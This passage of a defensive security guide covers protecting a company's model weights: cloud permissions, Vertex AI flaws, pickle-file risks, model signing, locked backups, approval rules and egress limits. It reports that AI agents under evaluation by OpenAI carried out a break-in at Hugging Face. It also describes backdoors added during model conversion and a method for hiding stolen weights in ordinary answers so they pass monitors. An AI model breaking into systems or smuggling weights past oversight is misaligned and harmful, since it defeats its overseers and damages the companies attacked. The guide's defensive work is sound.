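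Requiring IMDSv2 breaks software that still uses the old version. Amazon counts old-style requests on each machine, so the administrator can wait until the count reaches zero before requiring IMDSv2. Turning the metadata service off completely would give more protection, but it usually isn't worth it for the MLflow server, which would then need a stored key to access its storage. It makes more sense on machines that need no cloud permissions.

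#### Giving the server fewer permissions

Stolen credentials are less useful if the server's identity has fewer permissions. But AWS's *Set up IAM permissions for MLflow* provides a sample policy that lets the managed MLflow server read, write and list files in every S3 bucket, and the AWS page on creating the server recommends full S3 access. A company that follows either page also exposes any backups and customer records it keeps in S3 to anyone who steals the registry's credentials.

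The sample policy doesn't include permission to delete files, but it allows every storage action whose name begins with "Put". These include changing a bucket's access policy and setting a rule that makes Amazon delete files after a set number of days. A thief could therefore remove the company's protections or destroy the weights without sending a delete request.

The example company's server only needs to list, read and write files in the three team buckets. A policy limited to those actions and buckets would keep a thief out of everything else, but the thief could still reach the weights because the server needs access to them. Writing the policy might take an hour, and someone will have to revise it when a new MLflow feature needs another permission.

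#### Accepting requests only from the private network

A thief who steals credentials through an SSRF flaw will usually try them from another machine. The company can add a bucket rule that rejects any request made outside its private network connection to Amazon's storage. Stolen credentials and leaked download links then don't work from outside.

This rule doesn't stop an intruder who already controls a machine on the private network. It also makes remote work harder, since an engineer at home needs a virtual private network (VPN) to use a download link. MLflow recommends sending files through the tracking server when users can't reach the storage directly. Any backup service outside the network will need an exception, which weakens the rule.

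### Jobs and deployed models with broad rights

Training and serving jobs run code that the registry's administrator usually hasn't read, and that code can normally access everything the job's service identity can access.

*ModeLeak*, a 2024 report by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described two flaws in Google's Vertex AI. One affected custom jobs, which let users run their own code while training a model. The researchers needed only permission to create such a job. Once it was running, the job's service identity could read, write, create and delete every storage bucket in the project. The 20 testers at the example company are in much the same position. They can't download the weights from MLflow, but they can start a job that copies them.

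The other flaw let one deployed model expose the rest. The researchers put malicious code into a model and deployed it in a test project of their own. The code ran under an identity with read-only permissions, which were enough for the researchers to copy every other model deployed in the project, along with the adapters of its customised language models. An adapter is a set of extra weights trained on the customer's data. Google's web console had disabled the export button for these language models, but the files were in a bucket that the identity could read.

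Google has fixed both flaws. An attacker could have exploited the second without an account at the victim company, by publishing a useful-looking model and waiting for an employee to deploy it.

Unit 42 later found similarly broad permissions in another part of Vertex AI. Its report *Double Agents* describes how researchers deployed an AI agent, a program in which a model can use software tools, and had one of the tools request credentials from the metadata service. The agent's default identity could read every bucket in the customer's project. Hardening the metadata service does little against this, because code running on the machine can request credentials the proper way. Google has since changed the deployment process and documented which accounts the service uses. It also recommends that customers replace the default identity with one of their own.

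The example company can go further by giving its jobs no access to the weights bucket. The training job can upload through MLflow using its registry account, and the production machines can download the same way. The training job's cloud identity then needs access only to the training data, and the production machines' identity needs access only to the production logs. Evaluation jobs get an identity that can use only the testing team's bucket. An intruder in a training job could still download whatever the job's registry account can read, but only through MLflow, where the company can limit downloads. The main drawback is the time it takes to work out what each job needs, and some jobs will fail until their permissions are right.

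Unit 42 also recommends letting very few people deploy models in a project that contains sensitive ones, and keeping test systems separate from production. These controls would stop a tester from deploying a model downloaded from a public website alongside the company's own models. They would also slow experiments, because testers would need somewhere else to try new models.

#### When an intruder takes over the whole machine

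Separate identities are less effective if several jobs share a machine. In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face through a machine that processed datasets uploaded by users. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset ran code on this machine, and the intruders then gained control of the whole machine. From there they collected credentials for the cloud and for clusters (groups of connected machines), and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating carried out the intrusion.

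The intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. The company found no evidence that they had tampered with public models, and it checked that its software packages were clean. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it was still working out whether the intruders had reached customer or partner data. The finding about public models doesn't establish whether anyone copied private files.

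Hugging Face fixed the two weaknesses in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It also tightened its rules on what can run in its clusters. A smaller company can reduce the same risk by processing files from strangers on machines that run nothing else and hold no valuable credentials. An intruder might still take over such a machine, but would find little to use elsewhere. These machines will sometimes sit idle, which is expensive if they have graphics processors.

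### An encryption key as a second permission

Amazon encrypts files in S3 by default, but this doesn't protect the weights from someone who has permission to read the bucket, because Amazon decrypts each file before sending it. The default protects mainly against someone who gets hold of Amazon's physical disks.

The company can instead encrypt the weights with its own key in Amazon's Key Management Service (KMS). A user then needs permission to read the file and separate permission to decrypt with that key. The engineer with the forgotten billing access could no longer read the weights, because their account policy covers storage but not the key. A job with access to every bucket would fail for the same reason. If the company accidentally made the bucket public, strangers still couldn't read the weights, because they have no permission to use the key.

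This works only if the company grants permission to read the file separately from permission to use its key. If an administrator lets every job use every key, anyone who can read the file can also decrypt it. The company should let only the MLflow server's identity decrypt the weights, and ideally have someone other than the storage administrators control the key.

The encryption key doesn't protect the weights from a thief who has the server's credentials, because the server must be able to decrypt the weights to deliver them. It doesn't stop someone from using a presigned link, because Amazon applies the permissions of the identity that signed the link. It also doesn't prevent deletion, which requires no decryption.

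Setting this up may take some effort for a company that keeps its weights in one cloud account and runs its jobs in another. According to AWS re:Post, Amazon's help site, both accounts need access to the KMS key, and another account can't use Amazon's default storage key. MLflow can upload files with a chosen KMS key. Changing the bucket's default key affects only new files, so the company also has to re-encrypt the existing 140 GB with the new key by copying the files over themselves.

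S3 also lets customers supply their own encryption key with each request, but this doesn't work with MLflow's presigned links. The server would have to give the key to the client, so MLflow won't start with that combination.

The most serious risk of a separate key is losing it. If someone permanently deletes the key, nobody can read the weights still stored in the bucket. Amazon waits at least seven days before deleting a KMS key, which gives the customer time to notice and cancel. A backup encrypted with a different key would also protect against this loss, provided the same person can't delete both keys.

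### The example company's routes before and after

This table shows who can reach the 140 GB model by each route before and after the company makes these changes.

| Route to the weights | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MLflow's own permissions | Six people and three programs | The same |
| Personal storage keys | 40 people | Nobody |
| Presigned links | Anyone with the link, for up to a week | Anyone with the link on the private network, for five minutes |
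| MLflow server's identity | Every bucket, from anywhere | The three team buckets, from the private network |
| Training job's identity | Every bucket | Training data only |
| Evaluation jobs, which 20 testers can start | Every bucket | The testing team's bucket only |
| Production machines' identity | Every bucket | Production logs only |
| Cloud administrators | Two people | The same two people |

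Before the changes, all 40 users could copy the weights, although MLflow's settings allowed only six of them to. Afterwards, at most eight people can copy them with their normal permissions: the six in MLflow and the two cloud administrators. The encryption key makes it harder for the administrators to read the weights unnoticed, but a determined one could probably still decrypt them by starting a machine under the MLflow server's identity.

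The MLflow server is now the most valuable target. An intruder who can run code on it can use its identity from inside the private network and decrypt the weights, so the bucket rule and the key don't stop them. The company has to rely on upgrading the server quickly and blocking outsiders from reaching it.

If the company can't do everything at once, it should first upgrade MLflow and require IMDSv2 on the server, because attackers have already used that route. It should then cancel the personal keys and restrict the evaluation jobs, to close the routes open to the 34 users who don't need the weights. The private network rule and the encryption key can wait a few weeks, since a hurried mistake with either could cut off the production machines.

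## Keeping stored models from being replaced or deleted

The example company has limited who can copy its 140 GB model, but four MLflow accounts and both cloud administrators can still change it. An ordinary account could also change it if the company ran a version of MLflow with a flaw such as CVE-2026-2651.

Replacing a stored model can do more damage than copying it, because it changes what customers receive. If the replacement runs code on the production machines, the attacker can also use those machines' access to copy the original weights.

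### Files that run code when a program loads them

Pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them. One of those instructions can call almost any Python function, so a pickle file can contain a command that runs when a program loads the file. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a model file altered to delete everything on the machine. It lists several other common ways of saving a model that have the same weakness, including PyTorch's torch.save. Recent versions of PyTorch refuse most such instructions by default, but a programmer can turn that protection off.

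Upgrading MLflow can't fully prevent malicious models from running code, because the weakness lies in the file format. GitLab lists MLflow 0.5.0 "or newer" as vulnerable to malicious PyTorch models that run code, and has similar entries for TensorFlow and scikit-learn models.

The safetensors format avoids the problem because it holds only arrays of numbers and a short description of them, but many owners who convert a model keep the old file for people with older software. *PickleBall* (2025) found that Hugging Face repositories with both formats were downloaded 1.70 billion times a month. *DITTO* (2026) examined 10,023 recent and popular repositories there and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). Hugging Face's scanner had labelled 21 of the files "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution", leaving users to judge many files for themselves.

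A company can avoid that judgement for its own models. The example company should convert "assistant" to safetensors, delete the pickle version, and configure its production machines to load only safetensors files. Some older model files contain custom Python objects along with the weights, which makes them harder to convert.

Safetensors protects only the weight files. A model's folder also contains configuration files, such as the list of software the model requires. GitLab describes a flaw in MLflow 3.8.0 that let a malicious list run commands on the machine, because under one deployment setting MLflow copied the list into a command without checking it.

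### Names that lead to a different model

Customers can get a different model without any file changing. The easiest way to cause this is to move the "champion" alias to a different model. In MLflow 2.11.1, according to GitLab, an attacker could also create a second model with the same name as an existing one by encoding the name differently in a URL. A user who asked for the original might then get the attacker's model.

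On a public site, a name can also change owners. Hugging Face identifies a model by its account name and model name, and after someone deletes an account, anyone can register its name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, a report for Unit 42, showed how an attacker could exploit this. They searched the Hugging Face models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry offered for deployment and found several whose owners had deleted their accounts.

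The researchers registered one of these account names for each cloud service and uploaded a model under the old model name. Each model contained code that opened a connection back to them. When they deployed the models on Google's and Microsoft's clouds, they got a command line on the machines running the models. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose account names anyone could claim.

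Some of these projects had given no sign of trouble. If an owner deletes an account along with its models, downloads fail and somebody investigates. But if the owner first transfers the models to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address and downloads keep working. If a stranger then registers the old name and uploads a model there, the redirect stops and users receive the stranger's model.

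Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment, but the scans don't protect a company that downloads directly from Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano recommend requesting a specific revision of a model, identified by a long code, instead of the latest one, and keeping a checked copy in the company's own storage. If the example company trains "assistant" from a public model, this copy would also protect it against the public model's disappearance.

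### Separate the right to upload from the right to promote

Promoting a version means making it the one that customers use, which the training job's EDIT permission still allows.

The company can separate uploading from promotion by using two model names. The training job gets EDIT permission on "assistant-candidate" and its experiment, and loses access to "assistant". After approving a candidate, the deployment team starts the release job, which copies the files to a separate experiment and registers them as a new version of "assistant". The engineer who created "assistant" then needs only READ permission on it.

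The release job has to copy the candidate's files rather than register a version that points to them, because an intruder in the training job could still overwrite the originals after the approval. Downloading and uploading 140 GB at 1 gigabit per second takes just under 40 minutes in total, and the company stores the model twice until someone deletes the candidate.

### Make versions unchangeable and fetch them by digest

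Nobody should change a model version after its release, even to fix a small mistake in a configuration file. The corrected copy should get a new version number. Otherwise two machines can both run "version 7" and give different answers, and the testing team's results apply to only one of them.

Some registries can enforce this rule. Artifactory, for example, has a permission that lets users add files but not replace them. But several flaws that JFrog disclosed on 12 August 2026 undermined such protections. One of them, CVE-2026-68754, let someone with publish permission but no delete permission overwrite information about the layers of a container image. A container image is a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run, and some companies deliver models inside one.

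Attackers have used another of these flaws, CVE-2026-66384. Artifactory can keep local copies of container images from an outside source, so that a company's servers don't have to download them each time. Under particular settings for the outside source, a signed-in user could write data outside the folder meant for these copies. stack.watch's *Auth Write Outside Docker Cache Path in JFrog Artifactory* (2026) lists a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality, which means an attacker could alter data but not read it.

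JFrog rated the flaw medium, but CISA added it to the KEV catalogue in late August and gave federal agencies until 10 September to fix it (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws*). The public notices don't describe what the attackers changed, and nobody has reported a replaced model. JFrog fixed the flaw in versions 7.146.35 and 7.161.16. Those versions still have the more serious login flaw that JFrog disclosed later that month, so a company should install at least 7.146.38 or 7.161.20.

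A company can protect itself against such flaws by having the machine that loads the model check its digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single bit of the 140 GB changes the digest completely. Nobody has published a practical way to make a different file with the same digest.

For each release, the deployment team writes the approved model's digest into the production machines' configuration. A machine that downloads the model recomputes the digest and loads the files only if the two match. An intruder who overwrites the files or moves the "champion" alias can stop new machines from starting, but can't make them run a different model.

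The expected digest has to come from somewhere an intruder in the registry can't change, such as a code repository where a colleague reviews every edit. If MLflow supplied both the file and the digest, the intruder could replace both. But each release, including an urgent rollback, then requires a configuration change.

### Sign the model at release

A digest works well for machines whose configuration the company controls. Model signing lets other users, such as a customer who receives the files, check any release without getting a new digest through a separate channel each time.

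Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for these signatures. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, and works with models of any size or file type. For the example company, the process would be:

1. The release job computes a digest for every file in the model's folder, including the configuration files.
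2. It writes a list of the files and their digests. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* calls this list a manifest.
3. It signs the list with a private key and saves the list and signature in a separate file, without altering the model.
4. A machine that downloads the model uses the matching public key to check that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer.
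5. The machine computes each file's digest again and compares it with the list. If a file is missing, added or different, the machine refuses to load the model.

Checking the signer's identity in step 4 is essential, because an attacker can produce a valid signature with their own key. Only the release job should be able to use the company's key, because if the key is on the MLflow server, an intruder there can sign a replacement.

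A company can also sign models without keeping a long-lived key. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, can issue a temporary certificate tied to the signer's login. Its public service records signatures in a log that anyone can read, so using it would reveal when the company releases models, though it wouldn't expose the weights. Maruseac and colleagues also list private Sigstore installations and ordinary company certificates as options, and either is probably better for unreleased models.

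#### Who signs models now

Tools for signing are available, but few systems check the signatures automatically. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced the first full version of the signing software in April 2025 (*Launch of Model Signing v1.0*), and the common format followed in June. Google (2025) planned to build signing into model hubs and machine-learning frameworks so developers wouldn't have to change their training code. But Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*, released in October 2025, was still labeled "alpha", which usually means the software may change a lot.

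NVIDIA signs the models in its public catalogue, but Kliukovkin (2026) found in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that operators still had to set up the checks on downloaded models themselves. Kliukovkin has proposed adding these checks to KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models, and the project was still reviewing the proposal in July 2026. For now, the example company would have to add the check to its production machines' start-up script.

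### Verify the files while they download

Checking 140 GB could delay every new production machine, so it matters when the check runs. Kliukovkin found that downloading 140 GB of test files from cloud storage took 40.7 minutes. Computing the digests during a download added less than 0.1% to the time, or under three seconds here. Downloading first and then rereading the files added as much as 53%, which would be more than 20 minutes. The faster method is also safer, because operators are likely to switch off a check that adds 20 minutes during a busy period.

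An attacker may still be able to change the files after the check but before the program loads them. GitLab describes a flaw of this kind in MLflow. Versions before 3.11.0 could put downloaded models in a temporary folder that other accounts on the same machine could write to. The start-up script should use a folder that only the script can change, and give the program that runs the model read-only access. If the program restarts with the same files, the script should check them again.

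The signed list should include every file that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when the owner signs the weights but not the templates, the text that software wraps around a user's question. Signing and checking the whole folder prevents the attack. Public model sites rarely do this, because their users expect to edit templates freely. The example company should treat a changed template as a new version, even though this means signing 140 GB of unchanged weights again.

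### What a signature cannot show

A valid signature shows that the expected signer approved these exact files, but not that the model is safe or is the version the company wants to run now. If the company replaces version 3 because of a serious fault, version 3's signature remains valid, so an attacker could move "champion" back to it and pass the signature check. The digest in the production configuration would stop this, which is a good reason to use it along with signatures.

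#### Converted copies

A signature on the original weights doesn't cover a smaller copy made by rounding them. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that whoever makes the copy can add a backdoor (hidden behaviour the attacker can trigger) and then validly sign the result. To catch this, someone has to repeat the conversion and check that it produces exactly the same file.

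Liu and Tsai looked at 198 of the most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that offer converted copies of models in GGUF, a popular format. None recorded all the information needed to repeat the conversion reliably. The main gap was the conversion program's build environment, which GGUF has no field for. In a smaller trial, they worked out the missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. A company that makes its own copies is better placed, because it can record the program, its settings and the machine type, then have a second machine repeat the conversion before the release job signs the result.

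#### Sabotage before the release

An authorised person can also damage a model before anyone signs it. ByteDance has accused a former intern of something similar. In a statement quoted in Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*, the company said the intern "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project.

According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance alleges that the intern tampered with code in June and July 2024 because of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources. The company dismissed the intern that August and later sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Suing an intern, and for so much, is unusual in China, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). ByteDance said its official projects were unaffected. No court ruling on ByteDance's claims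 appears to be public.

If someone sabotaged "assistant" in this way, the release job would sign the damaged model, which would then pass every later check. The company would have to catch the problem earlier, by reviewing changes to the training code and testing each candidate before approval. Tests are good at detecting a general drop in quality but less good at finding a hidden trigger phrase. Including the versions of the code and training data in the signed folder would at least help investigators identify which models the sabotage affected.

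### Keep locked copies outside the registry

A company can detect a replaced model with digests and signatures, but to restore the original it needs copies that an intruder can't delete.

Amazon S3's Object Lock, like similar features from other large cloud providers, prevents anyone from deleting a version of a file before a date the company sets for it. In "governance" mode, people with a special permission can remove the lock early, but in "compliance" mode even the account's owner can't, short of closing the whole account. Someone can still upload a new file under the same name, and a program that requests the file by name alone will get the new one. The digest check prevents machines from using this substitute, and the lock keeps the original available.

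The lock should be in the storage service, because an intruder who becomes the registry's administrator can switch off the registry's own protections. The Hacker News reported that the attackers who took over Artifactory servers in August and September 2026 had that level of control. Keeping the copies in a separate cloud account run by different people also protects against a mistake or attack by the company's two cloud administrators. The release job should be able to add files to this account but not read or delete them.

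Locked copies are cheap compared with the model. At Amazon's usual US list prices, storing fifty versions of 140 GB each, or 7,000 GB in total, costs about $161 a month in standard storage (about $0.023 per GB) and about $7 a month in its cheapest archive ($0.00099 per GB).

| Where the 50 versions are | Cost per month | Wait before a download can start |
|---|---|---|
| All in standard storage | $161 | None |
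| All in the archive | $7 | Usually up to 12 hours |
| Newest three in standard storage, 47 in the archive | $16 | None for the newest three |

Even the most expensive choice costs about $1,900 a year, compared with an estimated $14 million to train a comparable model again. The figures exclude small request and retrieval charges. The mixed arrangement suits most companies, since an urgent restore will usually involve a recent version.

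Older versions are useful when nobody notices a problem for a while. ByteDance alleged tampering that lasted two months. In a similar case, a company that kept only two weeks of copies might have none from before the tampering began.

### Test whether the copies can be restored

The company should test its backups before it needs them, because a backup may be incomplete or unreadable. A few times a year, a tester should restore a locked version to a machine with no connection to the registry, check its digest and signature, and load it. The tester should then give the model a fixed set of questions and compare its answers with those saved at release. Small differences may come from new hardware or software, but large ones need an explanation.

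The test often shows that the company has saved too little. An old model may not load in current software, so the locked folder should include the version numbers of the programs that ran it, or a container image with the programs themselves. The company also needs a copy of MLflow's database, because without it there would be no record of which of the 50 folders of weights was the "champion". If the company encrypts the copies, the person restoring them needs access to the key.

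The person running the test should time it, because finding someone with access to the backup account on a weekend could take much longer than transferring the files. The test also prepares the company for a malicious deletion through a flaw like the one MLflow fixed in 2024, which let users with only EDIT permission delete files.

### When the company needs to delete a model

A company that locks a model against deletion may be unable to obey a legal order to delete it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. A company that had locked such models for ten years in compliance mode would have had to close its storage account to obey a similar order.

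Deleting models can also improve security. A model may have memorised passwords or customer records from its training data, and every extra copy gives a thief another target. Old versions are worth less than the current one, but recent ones may be nearly as good. If the company suspects that a model has a backdoor, it should remove the model from production but keep one copy for investigators to examine, stored where no production machine can reach it.

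A short lock that the company keeps renewing is a reasonable compromise. Suppose a monthly job resets the lock to 90 days on every version the company still wants. Each version then always has about 60 to 90 days left. To delete one, the company stops renewing its lock and waits at most 90 days. An intruder who disables the job would have to wait about two months before deleting anything, which gives the company time to notice, provided someone gets an alert when the renewal fails.

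If 90 days is too long, the company can encrypt each version with a separate key and destroy that key to make the locked copy unreadable. Destroying a key takes at least seven days on Amazon's cloud. But anyone who can destroy the keys can also make the backups unreadable, which weakens the lock's protection. A company that trains on personal data may need this option, and should give the right to delete keys to someone who has no other access to the models. Most others are probably better off with the 90-day lock alone.

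Whichever method it chooses, the company also has to find the copies outside the locked account. These include the candidate model's files, any smaller converted versions, the production machines' local copies, and files that MLflow keeps after someone deletes a training run. With a list of digests for every released and converted model, a script can identify an exact copy under any file name, but not a copy that someone has converted or trained further without recording it.

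## Deciding how strict to be: security levels, second approvals, transfer limits and legal duties

The example company has narrowed its permissions, closed the routes that bypass its registry and locked its backups. It could keep adding controls, but each one costs money and slows people down. How strict it should be depends mainly on who might want the weights and what they can do.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, proposes a scale of five security levels for this decision, SL1 to SL5. Each successive level is designed to withstand a stronger attacker and includes the controls of the levels below it.

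| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target at once | Login with a second factor, least privilege, access log, backups |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, tools that let staff use weights without copying them |
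| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encrypted memory while the model runs |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | Storage with no connection to outside networks, supervised access for everyone |

RAND listed 38 ways to attack a company's weights, asked experts how feasible each was for each class of attacker, and assigned defences to match. The levels therefore rest on expert judgement rather than on tests at real companies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would hold off any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The lower levels make a fairly dependable checklist, but the upper ones are closer to informed guesses.

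The scale covers only theft, so a company could reach a high level and still lack the digests and locked copies that protect against someone replacing or deleting a model.

### Where a registry's controls fall on the scale

Most of the example company's controls so far belong to SL1 and SL2. Individual logins, narrow permissions, prompt updates and backups are SL1 controls. SL2 adds keeping encryption keys in a key management service and keeping weights off laptops, a restriction the five training engineers would have to accept. The company still lacks other parts of SL2, such as regular security training for all staff and a way for outsiders to report flaws. RAND's main concern at SL2 is blind spots, so a company with an excellent registry but poor email security hasn't reached SL2.

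A registry's controls can't stop some attackers by themselves, however well the administrator sets them up:

- An engineer who may download the model can take a bribe.
- An intruder on a production machine can read the weights from memory after the registry has delivered them.
- Someone with access to the building can remove a disk or attach a device.
- A state-backed group may know a flaw in the registry software that nobody has reported, and can use it before a fix exists.

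RAND notes that extra spending on defending against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap in the defenses against another. A second, badly protected copy of the weights undoes the work of securing the first.

The host's security sets another limit. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that a model can be no more secure than the companies that host it. The post contends that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, including those at its hosts, and was unlikely to manage it. This is an outsider's inference, but the reasoning is hard to dispute for a laboratory whose cloud provider also trains competing models. The limit hardly matters for the example company, because Amazon's security is almost certainly better than its own.

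### Approval by a second person

Each of the six people who can download the model through MLflow can currently do so alone. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a stricter arrangement, part of the protections the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason. A second person then has to approve that request, and the permission expires after a limited time.

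Requiring a second account to approve downloads greatly reduces the risk from stolen accounts. Suppose each of the six accounts has a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a thief gets at least one is 1 − 0.98^6, or about 11%. If a download requires two accounts, the thief needs at least two of the six, and the chance falls to about 0.6%. Real accounts are less independent, since one convincing fake login page can fool several colleagues. Physical keys reduce this risk because they don't work on a fake page.

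None of MLflow's permission levels requires a second person's approval, so the company would have to build that step itself. It could remove the engineers' READ permission and have a small program grant it for four hours once a colleague agrees. That program needs the right to give others access, which makes its account worth stealing. The administrator could bypass the procedure, so changes to administrator rights also need a second approval.

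Second approval has two larger weaknesses. Production machines can't wait for a person to approve each read, so they keep permanent read access, and a thief who takes over one of them can read the weights without approval. The approver may also stop paying attention, and someone who approves 20 routine requests a month will probably approve the next one too.

The procedure also protects less against the people who may request access, since an engineer with an approved four-hour session can still copy the file during it. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard (AI Safety Level 3, a step on the company's own scale) excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it covers, meaning people who have access to systems that process weights or can request such access. All six people who may make requests at the example company fit that definition.

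To defend against the strongest attackers, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues propose in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) that at least one of the two people come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. They also suggest enforcing the rule with cryptography, by dividing a secret so that neither person can act alone and an administrator can't switch the rule off by editing a setting. The usual advice against collusion is to rotate the pairs.

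### Limits on how fast data can leave

Model weights are much larger than most of the output a language model sends to customers. Anthropic therefore uses egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights.

The time to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. The 140 GB model is 1,120 gigabits, so copying it takes about 19 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, about 31 hours at 10 megabits per second, and almost 13 days at 1 megabit per second.

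Suppose the example company's product gives a million answers a day, averaging 4 kilobytes each. That is 4 GB a day, or about 0.4 megabits per second on average. A limit of 10 megabits per second would leave plenty of room for busy hours and would stretch a 19-minute theft to more than a day. The delay helps only if somebody gets an alert and acts on it in that time.

The limit has to apply to total outgoing traffic, because a thief can open many connections at once. It has to cover traffic leaving the registry and the production machines as a group, not traffic between them, since a production machine that took 31 hours to load its model would be useless. The limit doesn't cover direct reads from the bucket, so it works only alongside the rule that restricts the bucket to the private network. The release job, which sends a locked copy of every new version to another account, needs an exception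 for that one destination.

In 2025, Anthropic described its transfer controls as preliminary. It expected the limits to eventually become low enough that a thief would have great difficulty removing a model before someone noticed. Introducing the controls had already improved the company's monitoring, because it had to work out how data was leaving its systems.

RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about transfer limits. Some considered them extremely useful and inexpensive in practice, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate work. Both views could be right, depending on the company. A text product uses so little bandwidth that a tight limit would barely affect it. A company that generates video for its customers, or moves unfinished models between data centres all day, has legitimate traffic that looks much like a theft.

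Thiergart and colleagues would put the transfer limit in hardware, so that an intruder who controls the software can't raise it. They also suggest reducing legitimate traffic, such as by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the protected area. They assume the model is much larger than the output the company needs to send, and say that a company for which this isn't true needs other controls.

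### How far a thief can shrink a model

The 31-hour figure also applies only if the thief sends all 140 GB. Engineers already compress models to a quarter of their size for everyday use, but they need the compressed model to run quickly. A thief can compress the model further, even if it then does not work until some further training repairs it.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much this helps. Their method divides each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest entry in a short list of typical patterns, so the file needs only the list and the entry numbers. It then compresses the remaining errors the same way, up to four times. After a simulated theft of the file, the researchers rebuilt the weights and trained them briefly on ordinary text.

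They measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25%. The original models used 16 bits per parameter.

| Model | Original score | Bits per parameter after compression | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) | 56.5% | 2.03 | 55.5% |
| | | 1.15 | 54.9% |
| | | 0.58 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B (7 billion parameters) | 70.5% | 3.01 | 65.5% |
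| | | 2.26 | 61.2% |
| | | 1.5 | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost less than two points when compressed to about a fourteenth of its original size. At the same size, a leading conventional method, AQLM, left it no better than guessing. The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits. At 2.26 and 3.01 bits, the new method was about as good as AQLM. But the researchers gave the larger model only 50 million tokens (pieces of words) of repair training, against a billion for the smaller one, so it's unclear whether larger models are harder to compress this way or this one needed more repair.

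The paper's most alarming figure is a 160-fold compression of Llama 3 70B, a model the same size as the example company's. The researchers judged the compression only by how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. They lacked the resources to run the compressed model, so the paper doesn't show whether it would still answer questions well.

Applied to the example company's model, the compression levels give these times:

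| Bits per parameter | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | Does the model still work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 31 hours | Yes, it is the original |
| 4 | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 8 hours | Yes, with some loss |
| 1.15 | 10 GB | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours | Nearly as well as before, in a much smaller model |
| 0.1 | 0.9 GB | 7 seconds | 12 minutes | Unknown |

A company that sets a transfer limit should therefore plan for a file of perhaps 10 GB, not 140 GB. At 1 megabit per second, 10 GB would still take 22 hours to transfer.

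#### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

Brown and colleagues also modelled a thief who faces much tighter controls. The thief has taken over a server that runs the model, but the owner inspects all outgoing traffic, so the only way out is to hide pieces of the weights inside normal answers to fake customers. The number of days this takes is:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

Here M is the model's size in bits and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits each customer receives per day, N is the number of fake customers, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the owner has a fixed chance p of catching the thief each day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

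The researchers assumed a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, roughly their estimate for GPT-4, with up to 200,000 fake customers, up to a tenth of each answer for hidden data, and a 0.1% daily chance of detection. They compressed the model to 1/32 of its size. The highest of those values give:

| What customers receive | Days without compression | Days with compression | Chance of success, without and with |
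|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 | 188 | 0.2% and 83% |
| Text and images | 118 | 3.7 | 89% and 99.6% |

These figures come from calculations, not tests, and two of the assumptions favour the thief. The first is 32-fold compression, which leaves half a bit per parameter, a level at which even the smaller Qwen model lost over eight points. The second is that the chance of detection stays at 0.1% a day even with 200,000 fake customers. At 2% a day, theft through text and images would succeed about 9% of the time without compression and 93% with it. Better detection alone would therefore do little to stop a thief who needs only four days.

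A smaller company faces little risk from this route. By the formula, a thief using 1,000 fake customers and text answers would need about 128 years to extract the example company's uncompressed model, or about nine years if it were compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, so the thief would look for an ordinary network connection instead.

#### Making stolen weights less useful

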